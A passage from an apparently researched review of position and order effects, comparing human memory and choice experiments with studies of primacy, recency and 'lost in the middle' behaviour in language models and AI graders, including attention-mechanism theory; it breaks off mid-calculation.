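Mantonakis and colleagues explain this as a series of contests. The first wine becomes the favourite, and each new wine has a 30% chance of replacing the current favourite. The first of five wines must survive four contests, which happens with probability 0.7⁴, or 24%. The last has to win only one. The same calculation for each position gives:

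| Wines tasted | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 30% | | | |
| 3 | 49% | 21% | 30% | | |
| 4 | 34% | 15% | 21% | 30% | |
| 5 | 24% | 10% | 15% | 21% | 30% |

The longer rows look much like a free-recall curve, although the taster needs to remember only the current favourite. The model predicts a small advantage for the last of three wines, which the experiment did not find. It fits best with the added assumption that a wine that wins late is harder to displace. Less knowledgeable tasters showed no recency effect, and the researchers attribute this to those tasters making fewer of the comparisons.

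The two-wine result matters most for the comparison with graders. A grader that prefers the first of two equal answers shows a position bias quite like the one in human choice, but different from the one in human recall.

The effect of order on people's choices also seems to depend on how good the options are. Li and Epley (2009), in *When the best appears to be saved for last*, argue that as people's memory of an option fades, their estimate of it drifts towards the average for its kind. If the average painting rates 5 out of 10, one that seemed an 8 might fall to a 7, and one that seemed a 2 might rise to a 3. The last painting therefore seems best when all are good, because its rating has fallen least, and the first seems best when all are poor, because its rating has risen most. Li and Epley demonstrated these effects in choices among paintings, singing auditions, jellybeans and faces.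 Memory does affect preference here, but a clearer memory of an option helps it only if the option is good.

Carney and Banaji (2012), in *First Is Best*, found a simpler pattern when people chose between options they saw in quick succession. People were more likely to choose the first of two consumer products, and being first helped even when the options were criminals. The result for criminals is compatible with Li and Epley's theory, which also predicts a preference for the first of two undesirable options. The result for consumer products is harder to reconcile with the theory if people found the products desirable. The short interval may explain the difference, since it leaves little time for memories to fade.

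Yin and colleagues claim that a shift between favouring early and late options as quality changes distinguishes language models from people. Li and Epley had already described such a shift in people, so its existence alone can't distinguish the two. The direction of the shift might distinguish them. Its mechanism might too, because a model choosing between two texts does not have to rely on a fading memory of the first.

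### Asking people and models at different times

Cekinmez, Wu and Griffiths (2026), in *Query Timing Produces Opposite Positional Biases Between LLMs and Humans*, compared judgements updated as evidence arrives with judgements made only at the end. The language models they tested departed from the human pattern, and newer models had stronger position biases than their predecessors. This is a reason not to assume that graders follow even the better-supported human rule, that step-by-step judgement leads to recency.

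The legal cases in Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave a different result. The researchers used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one part suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 each gave 720 final ratings of guilt on a scale from 1 to 10, sometimes after an intermediate rating between the two parts. The human ratings came from an earlier study of 120 judges, prosecutors, defence attorneys and lay people. The table gives the extra guilt when the incriminating part came last, calculated from the average ratings:

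| | One rating at the end | With an intermediate rating |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.84 | 1.77 |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 | 1.80 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

In people and both models, later evidence influenced the final rating more than earlier evidence did (recency), and the effect was larger when they had given an intermediate rating. But an intermediate rating raised GPT-4o's final rating in both orders, whereas in people it moved the final rating towards whichever evidence came last. The people in this study also showed recency when they gave only one rating, at the end, which Hogarth and Einhorn predicted but Qiao and Lagnado did not find.

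Bessis and colleagues show that the divergence Cekinmez and colleagues found across many models isn't universal. They don't refute it, because they tested only two models from one company on one kind of task. The bias also doesn't always grow in newer models, since GPT-5.2's was well below GPT-4o's.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) tested search agents, models that look up evidence for themselves. It varied only whether the first document on a page of search results supported the right answer or a wrong one. The researchers detected an advantage for the first document in nine models, between 7.6 and 66 percentage points. People who judge step by step tend to favour the latest evidence instead. When the models were given all the documents in full at the start, the researchers detected no order effect in nine of ten. But the two conditions also differed in what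 the models read, because a searching agent can stop before it opens the second document. Stopping early cannot be the whole explanation, since one model still adopted the wrong answer in 66% of the 181 trials in which it had opened a document supporting the right one.

### Is the bias unavoidable?

Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) make the strongest claim for a common cause in *Bias by Necessity*. They argue that any system that processes information in sequence, without access to what comes next, must favour what comes first. They offer a mathematical proof for language models with a causal mask and two experiments on people.

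Both experiments used anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a person's estimate towards it. In the first, 289 people estimated quantities such as the length of the Mississippi, and saw an implausible number either before or after background information. The number pulled their estimates more strongly when it came first. Wu and colleagues report a *d* (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores) of 0.52, within the 0.35 to 0.55 they had predicted. However, the averages they report, 0.51 and 0.68 with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.23, give a *d* of about 0.8, which is above that range. The prediction was also loose, because the part of their formula that comes from language models contributes only about 0.05, and a scaling constant from earlier anchoring research has to multiply it by 7 to 11 to reach the predicted range.

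The second experiment tested whether limited memory strengthens primacy. While making their estimates, 175 people held either a two-digit or a six-digit number in mind. The advantage of the early anchor was larger with six digits (*d* = 0.41). It was also larger among people with low working-memory capacity, at 0.61 in the lowest third and 0.24 in the highest. This is reasonable evidence that people give more weight to early information when their minds are busy. In Baddeley and Hitch's work, by contrast, a six-digit load left recency in recall intact, which is another sign that recall of an item and its influence on judgement depend on different things. But participants in the second experiment made estimates and did not choose between candidates, and Wu and colleagues list a capacity of about four chunks among the features of human memory that language models lack.

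The proof adds up the attention that each token receives from itself and from all later tokens. If every token spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, the first of four tokens receives 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼, or about 2.08, in each layer, and the last receives 0.25. The first step of the proof is the claim that earlier tokens always receive more in total, even when attention is uneven. Wu and colleagues derive this by cancelling the attention that later tokens give to the two positions being compared, which is valid only if those amounts are equal. If, in a text of three tokens, the second attends almost entirely to itself and the third almost entirely to the second, the totals are close to 1, 2 and 0, so the second token receives more than the first.

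The theorem also defines primacy very broadly. A model counts as having primacy bias if reversing its input changes the probability of some output, in either direction. This includes a model that always favours the last answer and one that distinguishes "dog bites man" from "man bites dog". The proof further assumes that the model's output depends on position. It therefore shows only that a model able to use word order will respond to order somewhere. It does not show whether the model changes its verdict when two answers swap places.

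Wu and colleagues add that removing the bias exactly, by averaging over every order, takes *n*! runs for *n* items. That is two runs for a pair but 3,628,800 for ten candidates, so the method is impractical for long lists.

Their evidence from language models is also dated. The 12 models they tested include GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3, all from 2024 or earlier, and the task was again numerical anchoring. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on multiple-choice exam questions, moving the correct answer through all four positions. When the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, answered directly after five worked examples, moving the correct answer lowered its accuracy by up to 56.9 percentage points. When it was given no examples but was told to think step by step, its scores differed by at most 5.1 points. The model's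 causal mask was the same in both cases, so the mask alone cannot determine the size of the effect.

With the same instruction, the much larger DeepSeek-V4 varied by only 1.5 points in English. Li and colleagues describe models that reason at length before answering as "nearly immune". But an exam question has a correct answer that reasoning can find, while a grader comparing two essays of almost equal quality has much less basis for choosing between them.

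## Do language models remember lists as people do?

Most work on language-model memory uses questions with a correct answer. Researchers put the information a model needs at different places in a prompt and count how often the model answers correctly. This suits the study of memory because it measures something close to recall. It provides little evidence about preference, however, and such questions are a poor substitute for close grading decisions.

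### The curves of 2023

In Liu and colleagues' test of how well models find an answer among documents, the documents were up to 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Those without the answer were the ones that a search system had ranked as most relevant to the question. With 20 passages, accuracy depended on where the right one stood:

| Model | 1st | 5th | 10th | 15th | 20th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
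| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 75.8% | 57.2% | 53.8% | 55.4% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 59.9% | 55.9% | 56.8% | 57.2% | 60.1% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did slightly worse with the answer in the middle of its prompt than with no passages at all, when it got 56.1% right. "Lost in the middle" became the usual name for this dip, which only roughly resembles the serial position effect. People recall the end of a long list better than the beginning, whereas GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 22 points higher with the answer at the beginning than in the middle, and only 9 points higher with it at the end. Claude-1.3's accuracy barely changed with the answer's position.

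In a simpler test, the models had to look up a random string in a list of up to 300 pairs and return its partner. Several did worst when the pair was in the middle of the list. When the prompt gave the string before the list as well as after it, every model scored nearly perfectly, and one version of GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 45.6% at its worst position to 100%. The lower scores in the middle were therefore not caused by the list being too long for the models to hold. The same change made little difference with the Wikipedia passages, where finding the answer takes more than matching a string.

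Janik (2023), in *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models*, found similar curves in GPT-J, a small model by today's standards. The prompt listed up to 20 facts, such as "Paul has a guitar", followed by some unrelated text. It ended with the start of one of the listed sentences, which the model had to complete. GPT-J did best on facts from the two ends of the list. In the Pythia family of models, early facts had an advantage at every model size, but late facts had one only at some sizes, which did not include the smallest. Janik thinks the models learned these patterns from human writing, which is one of several explanations for the curve.

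Janik also varied the text between the facts and the question, which bears on the prediction that filler should remove the last item's advantage. For GPT-J, the content of the filler mattered much more than its length. Repeating the words "Humpty Dumpty" about ten times made the model more accurate, and further repetitions lowered its accuracy only slowly. Ten new facts lowered accuracy more than meaningless filler of similar length. Accuracy fell most when the new facts concerned the same people, and the advantage of the last items then disappeared. In Glanzer and Cunitz's experiment, by contrast, counting aloud removed recency even though the numbers were unrelated to the words.

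### Recognition of short lists

*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) reports seven classic memory tests on GPT-4.1 and two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In several tests, the model read 32 to 40 sentences that each placed a person in a location. It then answered yes-or-no questions about those sentences and about false ones that recombined the same people and places. GPT-4.1 became less accurate as the list grew. Its accuracy also fell from 99.1% to 91.5% when each person and place appeared in two sentences instead of one. People show this second effect too, which psychologists call the fan effect.

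A larger version of the test paired invented objects with invented locations, and each name appeared in between one and 20 pairs. GPT-4.1 recognised 97.0% of the true pairs when names appeared once and 98.8% when they appeared 20 times. Over the same range, the share of false pairs it accepted rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. Part of that rise could come from a greater readiness to say yes to anything. A standard measure of recognition, *d*′, allows for this:

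*d*′ = Φ⁻¹(share of true items accepted) − Φ⁻¹(share of false items accepted)

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. From the rates above, *d*′ falls from about 2.8 to 2.2. The model therefore became worse at telling true pairs from false ones, though by less than the false acceptances alone suggest. It seldom rejected a true pair. If graders make the same kind of error when they read several answers to one question, they will more often credit one answer with another's claim than overlook a claim.

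Some of the other similarities to people are weaker than they appear. Longer lists clearly reduce the share of words that people recall, but Cao and colleagues note that list length has little or no effect on human recognition once researchers control for attention and delay. The model's decline in recognition therefore matches human recall rather than human recognition. The evidence on false memory is also mixed. After studying "bed", "rest" and "tired", people often believe they also saw "sleep". GPT-4.1 accepted such words 11.4% of the time, compared with 5.3% for other words that were not on the list, while the two open models rejected every one.

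Cao and colleagues tested three models for a serial position effect by giving them six lists of 12 words, each followed by a recognition test. The models recognised every word at every position. Cao and colleagues count this as a difference from people, who recall fewer words from the middle of such lists. But they also say that the human curve is usually flatter in recognition than in recall, as it was in Poltrock and MacLeod's experiment. The models' flat curve is therefore not very different from what people produce on the same test. And because the models made no errors on the studied words, the test could not have detected a small effect of position.

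Recognition tests also remove the memory search that limits how much people recall from long lists. The test supplies the word, so a model with the list still in its prompt only has to find a match.

A closer comparison comes from Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), who trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a small Llama model on free recall itself, in a paper also called *Lost in the Middle*. They shuffled the target lists so that training would not reward any particular order of recall, and scored the models with the measures psychologists use for people, including the serial position curve. They attribute the dip in the middle to the demands of retrieval. Because these models were trained specifically to recall lists, they show what a language model can learn to do, which may differ from what an ordinary grader does.

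### Moving a known answer

The best evidence on recent models comes from Li and colleagues. For each model, they reported the gap in accuracy between the best position for the correct item and the worst:

Δ = highest accuracy − lowest accuracy

The multiple-choice exam questions covered 57 subjects and were given with a prompt that included an instruction to think step by step. In a separate document test, one of 20 documents contained the answer and was placed 1st, 5th, 10th, 15th or 20th. The eight models ranged from 1.7 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The table gives the gaps for four of these models in percentage points.

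| Model | Options, English | Options, Chinese | Options, Arabic | Documents, English | Documents, Chinese | Documents, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 5.1 | 19.5 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 8.5 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.9 | 2.6 | 29.5 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

The gap can never be negative, so chance alone will usually make it larger than zero. GPT-5.2's gap of 2.1 points on the English documents is about ten of 500 questions, which is compatible with position having almost no effect. Its gap of 20.8 points on the Chinese options is about 300 of 1,425 questions, far too many to explain by chance.

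Larger models usually had smaller gaps, and most models did better in English than in other languages, but neither pattern was reliable. In Arabic, Qwen3-32B's gap on the options was more than twice that of the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B. The rest of the prompt also affected the gap. When DeepSeek-V3.2 answered directly in English, adding five worked examples raised its gap from 1.6 to 10.1 points.

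The two tests also produced differently shaped curves. With documents, most models did best when the right one was near the beginning or the end, as Liu and colleagues had found. With options, models generally did much better when the right one came first than when it was in any other position. Free recall resembles the document pattern but not the option pattern, since people show no clear position effect on lists of four words. The advantage of the first option looks more like the wine tasters' preference for the first of two identical wines. But position may not be the cause, because the first option was always labelled "(A)" and some models may favour that letter.

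The document test was fairly easy, because Li and colleagues chose the other 19 documents at random and most were unrelated to the question. In 2023, Liu and colleagues found that random passages made the task easier but didn't remove the dip. So the small gaps in 2026 suggest real progress, but they don't show how well the same models would do with 20 documents on one subject, which is closer to a grader's task.

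*Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports much larger effects in some recent models. The researchers put a school mathematics problem at different places in about 8,000 tokens of filler that included worked solutions. With the problem in the middle, Kimi K2.5 solved 40% of 50 problems and a Qwen model solved 4%. Repeating the problem in the middle raised Kimi's score to 92% but left Qwen's at 4%. With the second copy at the end, all nine models scored within 4 points of their accuracy when the problem appeared only at the end. At 64,000 tokens, a second copy at the end fully restored accuracy in only two of the four models where the researchers could measure it. The other two fell 10 and 12 points short.

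The models could clearly solve the problems, so the failures were due to position. Perhaps a problem in the middle of solved ones does not stand out as the one to solve. In Li and colleagues' document test, the question came last, so the task was clear. If the models failed because they could not tell which problem to solve, the failure has more to do with following instructions than with remembering a list.

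Training can also change the curve. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026) followed Hunyuan-A13B through further training on long texts. At first, the model had the most difficulty predicting answers that lay 30% to 80% of the way through inputs of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens. This weakness in the middle shrank as training continued.

Li and colleagues found the flattest curves when models reasoned at length before answering. They tested this on only two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4, so "nearly immune" is a strong phrase for the evidence. On multiple choice, V4 already had little bias, and its accuracy fell when it reasoned at length.

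The researchers examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better in its reasoning mode, to find out why reasoning helped with documents. Without reasoning, the model had failed to reconcile conflicting documents in 25 cases and had cited documents but missed the most relevant one in 18. The other 22 had no clear explanation. Reasoning seems to have helped the model compare documents at least as much as it helped the model find the relevant ones. This is encouraging for AI graders because grading is mostly comparison.

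### Capacity when the whole list is in view

A person can hold about four chunks in mind. A language model has no obvious equivalent, since it can attend to every token in its prompt. It does have a context window, which limits how much text it can take in at once. Veseli, Chibane and colleagues (2025) propose in *Positional Biases Shift as Inputs Approach Context Window Limits* that position effects depend on how full that window is.

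They tested six open models with windows of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. Each prompt contained a short passage, such as one stating that Julie is younger than Julian and Samantha is younger than Julie. The researchers put it first, in the middle or last, and added irrelevant text until the prompt filled between 6% and 100% of the window. They measured the dip as

(first − middle) + (last − middle)

where each term is the accuracy at that position, and counted it as zero unless both differences were positive. If a model scored 90% at the beginning, 70% in the middle and 85% at the end, the dip would be 20 + 15, or 35 points.

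The dip was strongest when the prompt filled no more than half of the window. Beyond that, accuracy for the first position fell to or below that of the middle, while accuracy for the last position held up. When the window was nearly full, models used a passage better the closer it was to the end. Ward and colleagues saw a somewhat similar change in people, whose recency effect grew larger than their primacy effect as lists went from eight words to fifteen.

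Liu and colleagues' results are hard to fit into Veseli and colleagues' account. Liu and colleagues used 20 passages totalling about 2,900 tokens, which filled roughly 70% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's 4,000-token window and 18% of the window in its 16,000-token version. Primacy should therefore have been much weaker in the 4,000-token version, but the two versions had almost identical accuracy, with 75.8% and 75.7% at the first position and 53.8% and 54.1% at the tenth. This may be because they were nearly the same model and the advertised limit did not reflect how OpenAI had trained them. If so, how much of the advertised window is filled is an unreliable guide to where a model will begin to struggle.

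Veseli and colleagues also asked two questions about each passage. The first could be answered from a single sentence ("Is Julie younger than Julian?"), and the second required combining two ("Is Samantha younger than Julian?"). Models were much more likely to answer the second correctly when they had answered the first correctly. For Qwen-2.5-32B, accuracy on the second question was 82% after a correct first answer and 38% after a wrong one. Position also had much less effect on the second answer when the first was correct. The researchers conclude that position effects in reasoning come largely from failures to find the information.

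This is plausible, but the correct answers to the two questions in each pair were either both yes or both no. A model that leaned towards "no" would tend to get both right or both wrong, whether or not it had found the passage. Accuracy was 38% on a question where guessing would give 50%, which suggests a bias of this kind.

Wang and Sun (2025) offer a different idea of capacity in *Unable to Forget*. They gave models a stream of updates in which each new value for an item replaced the previous one, then asked for the latest value. According to *Learning to Forget* (2026), the models' wrong answers in this test tended to be values that later updates had replaced. Psychologists call this proactive interference, meaning that older material gets in the way of newer material.

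In models from 0.6 billion to more than 600 billion parameters, accuracy fell by about the same number of points each time the amount of interfering material doubled. If a model scored 90% with 4 old values and lost 10 points per doubling, it would score 80% with 8 and 50% with 64. The decline did not depend on the length of the input, and it never levelled off.

Wang and Sun treat resistance to interference as a measure of the model's working memory. Whether or not that is the right name, this limit differs from that of a store with room for four chunks. All the items remain in the prompt when a fifth arrives, but the model gradually becomes worse at choosing among similar ones. Being last also helps less than the recency effect would suggest, since the models fail to return the latest value.

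Neither kind of capacity seems to limit an ordinary pairwise comparison much. Two answers of 500 tokens each fill less than 1% of a 128,000-token window, far below the smallest share that Veseli and colleagues tested. Two answers also create little interference compared with a long run of updates. Capacity could matter more for a list of 30 similar answers.

### Induction heads and the order of recall

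A serial position curve shows which items people recall, but not how recalling one item leads to recalling another. After recalling a word, people tend to recall one from a nearby position in the list, more often a later one than an earlier one. Some parts of a language model behave in a related way.

Each layer of a model contains several attention heads, which perform the attention step separately with their own weights. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next. If a prompt contains "cat table" and later "cat", the head makes "table" more likely. In one version, a head in an early layer finds the first "cat" and passes on its position, and a head in a later layer uses that position to look up the token after it.

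Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, compare these heads with a theory of free recall that developed from Howard and Kahana's drifting context. The theory adds a weight, β, to their rule for updating context:

**t**ᵢ = ρ**t**ᵢ₋₁ + β**t**ᵢᴵᴺ

β is the weight on the new part, and ρ adjusts to keep the length of **t**ᵢ at 1. If β is 1, ρ is 0 and the context contains only the latest word. Recalling each word then always leads to the next, so the whole list comes back in order. If β is 0.7, ρ is about 0.71 when the old and new parts have nothing in common. Words then share much of their context with their neighbours, and recall sometimes skips forwards or moves back, as it does in people.

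On this theory, copying a list in order and human free recall are the same process with different settings. The setting also varies between people. Among 171 participants, those who recalled the most words were more consistent than the others in following each word with the next one on the list. Ji-An and colleagues found induction heads in GPT-2 whose attention resembled the human pattern. These heads attended more to tokens near the match than to distant ones, and more to tokens after the match than to those before it.

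In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained their own GPT-2 models and found a less human pattern. Attention declined gradually after the matched token, falling to about 37% of its previous level every three tokens, but there was no such gradual slope before it. The models' predictions mostly favoured the next token in the original order, and this tendency disappeared when the researchers removed the induction heads.

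Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, tested larger models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They showed each model 500 common words in random order, repeated one word from the middle, and recorded the probability the model gave to every other word as the next one. They averaged the results over 5,000 shuffled lists to remove the effect of words that naturally go together. The versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma trained to follow instructions all gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one, and almost no extra probability to its other neighbours. People in free recall step forward in the same way, but they also step backward to earlier words.

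Removing induction heads weakened the step to the next word. In Mistral, the next word had a probability of 1.4% after the researchers removed 100 induction heads, compared with 6.9% after they removed 100 other heads. Both probabilities are small, and the models had no instruction to recall anything. In Llama the step was barely visible. But when Llama's prompt included examples of lists copied out in order, it moved from each letter to the correct next one 98% of the time. Removing 50 induction heads reduced this to 28%, while removing 50 other heads reduced it only to 90%. Llama could evidently recall a list in order when given such examples, so its flat curve in the first test was not due to a lack of ability.

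*Beyond Semantics* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by the same group, looked at what happens when a word appears several times with a different continuation each time. All seven models favoured words that had followed an earlier occurrence, but differed in which occurrence had the most influence. Mistral favoured later ones, while Falcon-Mamba, which has no attention heads, favoured earlier ones. Gemma favoured the middle when there were few repetitions and the end when there were many.

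Candidate answers to the same question often share a phrase and then continue differently, for example by giving different dates for one event. A grader that copies the wrong continuation might attribute one answer's date to the other. Judging by these models, the error would favour the first answer in some graders and the second in others, so a general rule of primacy or recency would not predict its direction.

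## What inside a language model favours early or late positions?

Some position effects may come from a language model's design rather than from anything it has learned about lists. Most current models are transformers, which are based on attention. Recent theories describe how much each token in a prompt can affect a transformer's next word. These theories can produce a U-shaped curve, in which the first and last tokens have the most influence, without assuming a memory store or rehearsal. But this influence is not the same as a grader's preference for an early or late position.

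### Stacked masks favour the first token

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, traced how tokens influence one another across attention layers. In the first layer, the last token draws directly on the tokens before it. In the second, it draws on representations that already contain information from earlier tokens. The causal mask lets a token contribute only to its own representation and those of later tokens, so the first token can contribute to all of them. Each extra layer therefore adds more routes from the first token to the last.

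If each token in a four-token text spreads its attention evenly over itself and all earlier tokens, then after one layer each token has an influence of 0.25 on the last. After two layers, a token's influence is the average of the weights that all four tokens give it. For the first token, that is (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)/4, or 0.52. The second has 0.27, the third 0.15 and the last 0.06.

Wu, Wang and colleagues prove that, even when attention is uneven, all influence moves to the first token as the number of layers grows without limit. They assume that the model's weights stay within fixed bounds, so each token gives at least a small share of its attention, ε, to every token it can use. Some influence then moves to earlier tokens in every layer, and none can move back. The influence of token *j* after *t* layers is at most a constant times (1 − (*j* − 1)ε)ᵗ. If ε is 0.01, this upper limit shrinks by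 1% per layer for the second token and by 10% for the eleventh.

Position encoding, which gives a model information about token positions, can instead favour recent text. One method subtracts a fixed amount *m* from the attention score for each token of distance. When Wu, Wang and colleagues combined this with the mask, the most influential position after *t* layers was about *t*/(*e*ᵐ − 1) tokens back. With *m* = 0.5, that is about 15 tokens after 10 layers and 46 after 30, so adding layers gradually overcomes the preference for recent text. Rotary position encoding (RoPE), the most widely used method, has a similar but weaker effect in their analysis.

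### Residual connections preserve the last token

Trained models do not pass all influence to the first token. Wu, Wang and colleagues called this discrepancy an open problem, and their theorem leaves out residual connections. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, add them by treating each layer as a mixture:

**R** = (1 − λ)**I** + λ**A**

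Here **A** describes how attention moves information between tokens, **I** leaves every token as it was, and λ is the share of the result that comes from attention. Multiplying the **R** of every layer gives each token's influence on the last one. The table continues the example of four tokens with even attention:

| Layers | Residual share (1 − λ) | 1st token | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
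| 1 | 0% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0% | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

With two layers and a residual share of 50%, the curve is U-shaped, because the last token keeps a quarter of the influence through the residual connections alone. With ten layers and the same share, influence concentrates on the first token again, but raising the share to 90% brings back the U shape.

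Herasimchyk and colleagues prove that extra layers with a causal mask move influence towards earlier tokens, while a larger residual share or a position encoding that favours recent text moves it towards later ones. The proofs assume that later tokens give a smaller share of their attention to any given opening stretch of the text. The averaged attention patterns they measured almost always fit this assumption, with exceptions in about 0.42% of comparisons for models with rotary encoding.

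To test the theory, they estimated λ in each layer of trained models from the size of the change that attention made there. They then compared each token's predicted influence with its measured influence, which is how much a tiny change to the token altered the probability of the predicted next word. The error is the average distance that influence would have to move to make the predicted curve match the measured one, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of model and dataset, the error averaged 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed residual share of 50%, and 0.09 with the estimated shares. In a 256-token text, these errors are about 158, 153 and 23 tokens.

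The fit is good, and the influence measurements were not used to estimate λ. But the estimates came from trained models, so training could still explain part of the U shape. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) raises this objection and examines models before training. Their weights are random, so attention is spread almost evenly across words, as in the example. In an untrained 24-layer version of Qwen2-0.5B, measured influence was U-shaped over 2,048 tokens and had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the theory's predictions. Removing the rotary encoding made almost no difference.

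The encoding can still matter after training, once attention scores carry information. In *Eliminating Position Bias of Language Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave 20 documents to a trained Llama-3-8B and compared its normal results with its results when they switched off attention between documents. They concluded that the mask generally favours distant text and that rotary encoding favours nearby text.

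Chowdhury also examined the trained version of Qwen2-0.5B. The U-shaped influence curve remained, and the ratio of its highest point to its lowest grew from about 100 to about 1,000. Training also added sharp spikes of influence where one document ended and another began. Chowdhury concludes that ordinary training doesn't overcome the effect of the design, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one small trained model. Chowdhury does not claim that influence measures retrieval accuracy, and the two can differ. In Li and colleagues' English document test, DeepSeek-V4's accuracy barely varied with position, although its design presumably also gives it an uneven influence curve.

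### Training for different kinds of recall

A model's training also affects the shape of its curve. Salvatore and colleagues trained models from scratch on free recall of lists of 64 nouns, keeping the design fixed and varying the task. In one task the model had to reproduce the whole list in any order, and in another only the last *n* words, where *n* was a random number from 1 to 7. The second task therefore required the last word in every trial, the fourth from the end in four trials out of seven, and no word before the last seven.

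| Training task | Result |
|---|---|
| The whole list | Near-perfect recall in all three models, usually starting with the first word and moving forward |
| The last few words | Better recall of words nearer the end |
| Both | U-shaped recall in both sizes of GPT-2; almost perfect recall in Llama, which started from either end of the list |

Recency follows directly from the second task, which rewarded models for remembering recent words. Primacy is harder to explain because the first task needed every word equally. Salvatore and colleagues cite a mathematical analysis in which starting at the beginning is the best strategy for recalling a whole list. They also suspected that reading in one direction contributes to primacy, so they trained two other designs on the same task. A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates an internal state, showed strong primacy. T5, whose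 encoder lets every word draw on words both before and after it, recalled words from all positions about equally well and was equally likely to start recall at any position.

Both explanations therefore have support, since changing only the task changed the curve, and so did changing only the design. Wu, Wang and colleagues found something similar in small networks trained to match one item to another in a list. Networks with position encoding did worst in the middle when the training data favoured both ends of the list, but not when the data favoured no position. The evidence for the design explanation is slightly weaker than it looks, because T5 differs from GPT-2 in more than its mask.

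The comparison with people is also looser than Salvatore and colleagues suggest. After training on whole lists, their models recalled nearly everything, so the primacy was mainly in where recall began. People also start recalling short lists from the first word, but they usually start longer ones near the end. The models' behaviour on 64 words is closer to copying a list in order than to human recall. A grader doesn't have to reproduce a list, so it gains nothing from starting at the beginning.

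### Attention sinks

An attention sink is an early token that receives much of the attention from other tokens, whatever its meaning. In attention, the model compares a token's query with the keys of the tokens it can use, and gives closer matches more weight. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink to a learned constant that GPT-2 adds to every query. The position signal for the first token closely matches this constant, while the signals for later positions do not, so every token attends strongly to the first one. This explanation cannot apply unchanged to Llama models, which have neither the constant nor a fixed signal for each position.

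Salvatore and colleagues tested whether attention sinks contribute to primacy by disabling the attention layers in which the first token received an average weight above 0.8. In models trained on whole lists, this reduced recall most for the first word. Recall also fell across the rest of the list, except for the last few words, where it did not change significantly. In the GPT-2 models trained on both tasks, the U-shaped curve disappeared, while Llama lost accuracy only near the start of the list.

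Disabling whole layers is an imprecise test because those layers do other things too. As a control, the researchers disrupted attention to other positions, which harmed recall only locally. This is reasonable evidence that the sink itself matters. But a grader's prompt normally begins with instructions, so a sink on the first token gives the first answer no direct advantage, even if it helps the model keep track of the whole text.

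### Models without attention

A language model can have a U-shaped curve without using attention. Mamba, which has no attention, reads a text once and stores information from it in a fixed-size internal state that it updates at every token. In *Emergence of Primacy and Recency Effect in Mamba*, Airlangga, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2025) gave Falcon Mamba 7B lists of 8 to 128 short statements, such as "Mike likes Sara", then asked it to complete one of them. It did best on statements near either end, and the dip in the middle was deeper when every statement used the same verb.

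Mamba's state is divided into many channels, each with gates that set how much of its content survives the next token. A channel that keeps 90% of its content at each token has 12% left after 20 tokens, while one that keeps 99.9% has 98% left. Fast decay therefore favours recent statements. Airlangga and colleagues linked primacy to a small set of slowly decaying channels, many of them in a single layer. When they disrupted these channels while the model read the first statement, its recall of that statement dropped sharply. Disrupting the same number of randomly chosen channels had little effect.

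Putting random words between the list and the question also lowered Mamba's recall at every position, especially near the end. This is similar to what Glanzer and Cunitz found when they had people count aloud after a list. The comparison with human memory stores is more natural here than for a transformer, since Mamba has to answer from a limited state rather than from the text itself. The result also shows that similar curves can have different causes, so a U-shaped curve in an AI grader would not be enough to identify the mechanism that produced it.

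### From influence to preference

The theories describe the influence of single tokens, whereas a grader compares two long passages with other text around them. Chowdhury's formula for long texts makes it possible to see what difference this makes. With *H* layers of even attention and no residual connection, the density of influence at relative position *x* (from 0 at the start to 1 at the end) is

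(ln(1/*x*))ᴴ⁻¹/(*H* − 1)!

For two layers this is simply ln(1/*x*). Suppose the opening instructions and the question take up the first 20% of the prompt, each answer takes 35%, and a closing instruction takes the last 10%. Adding up the influence over each part gives these shares:

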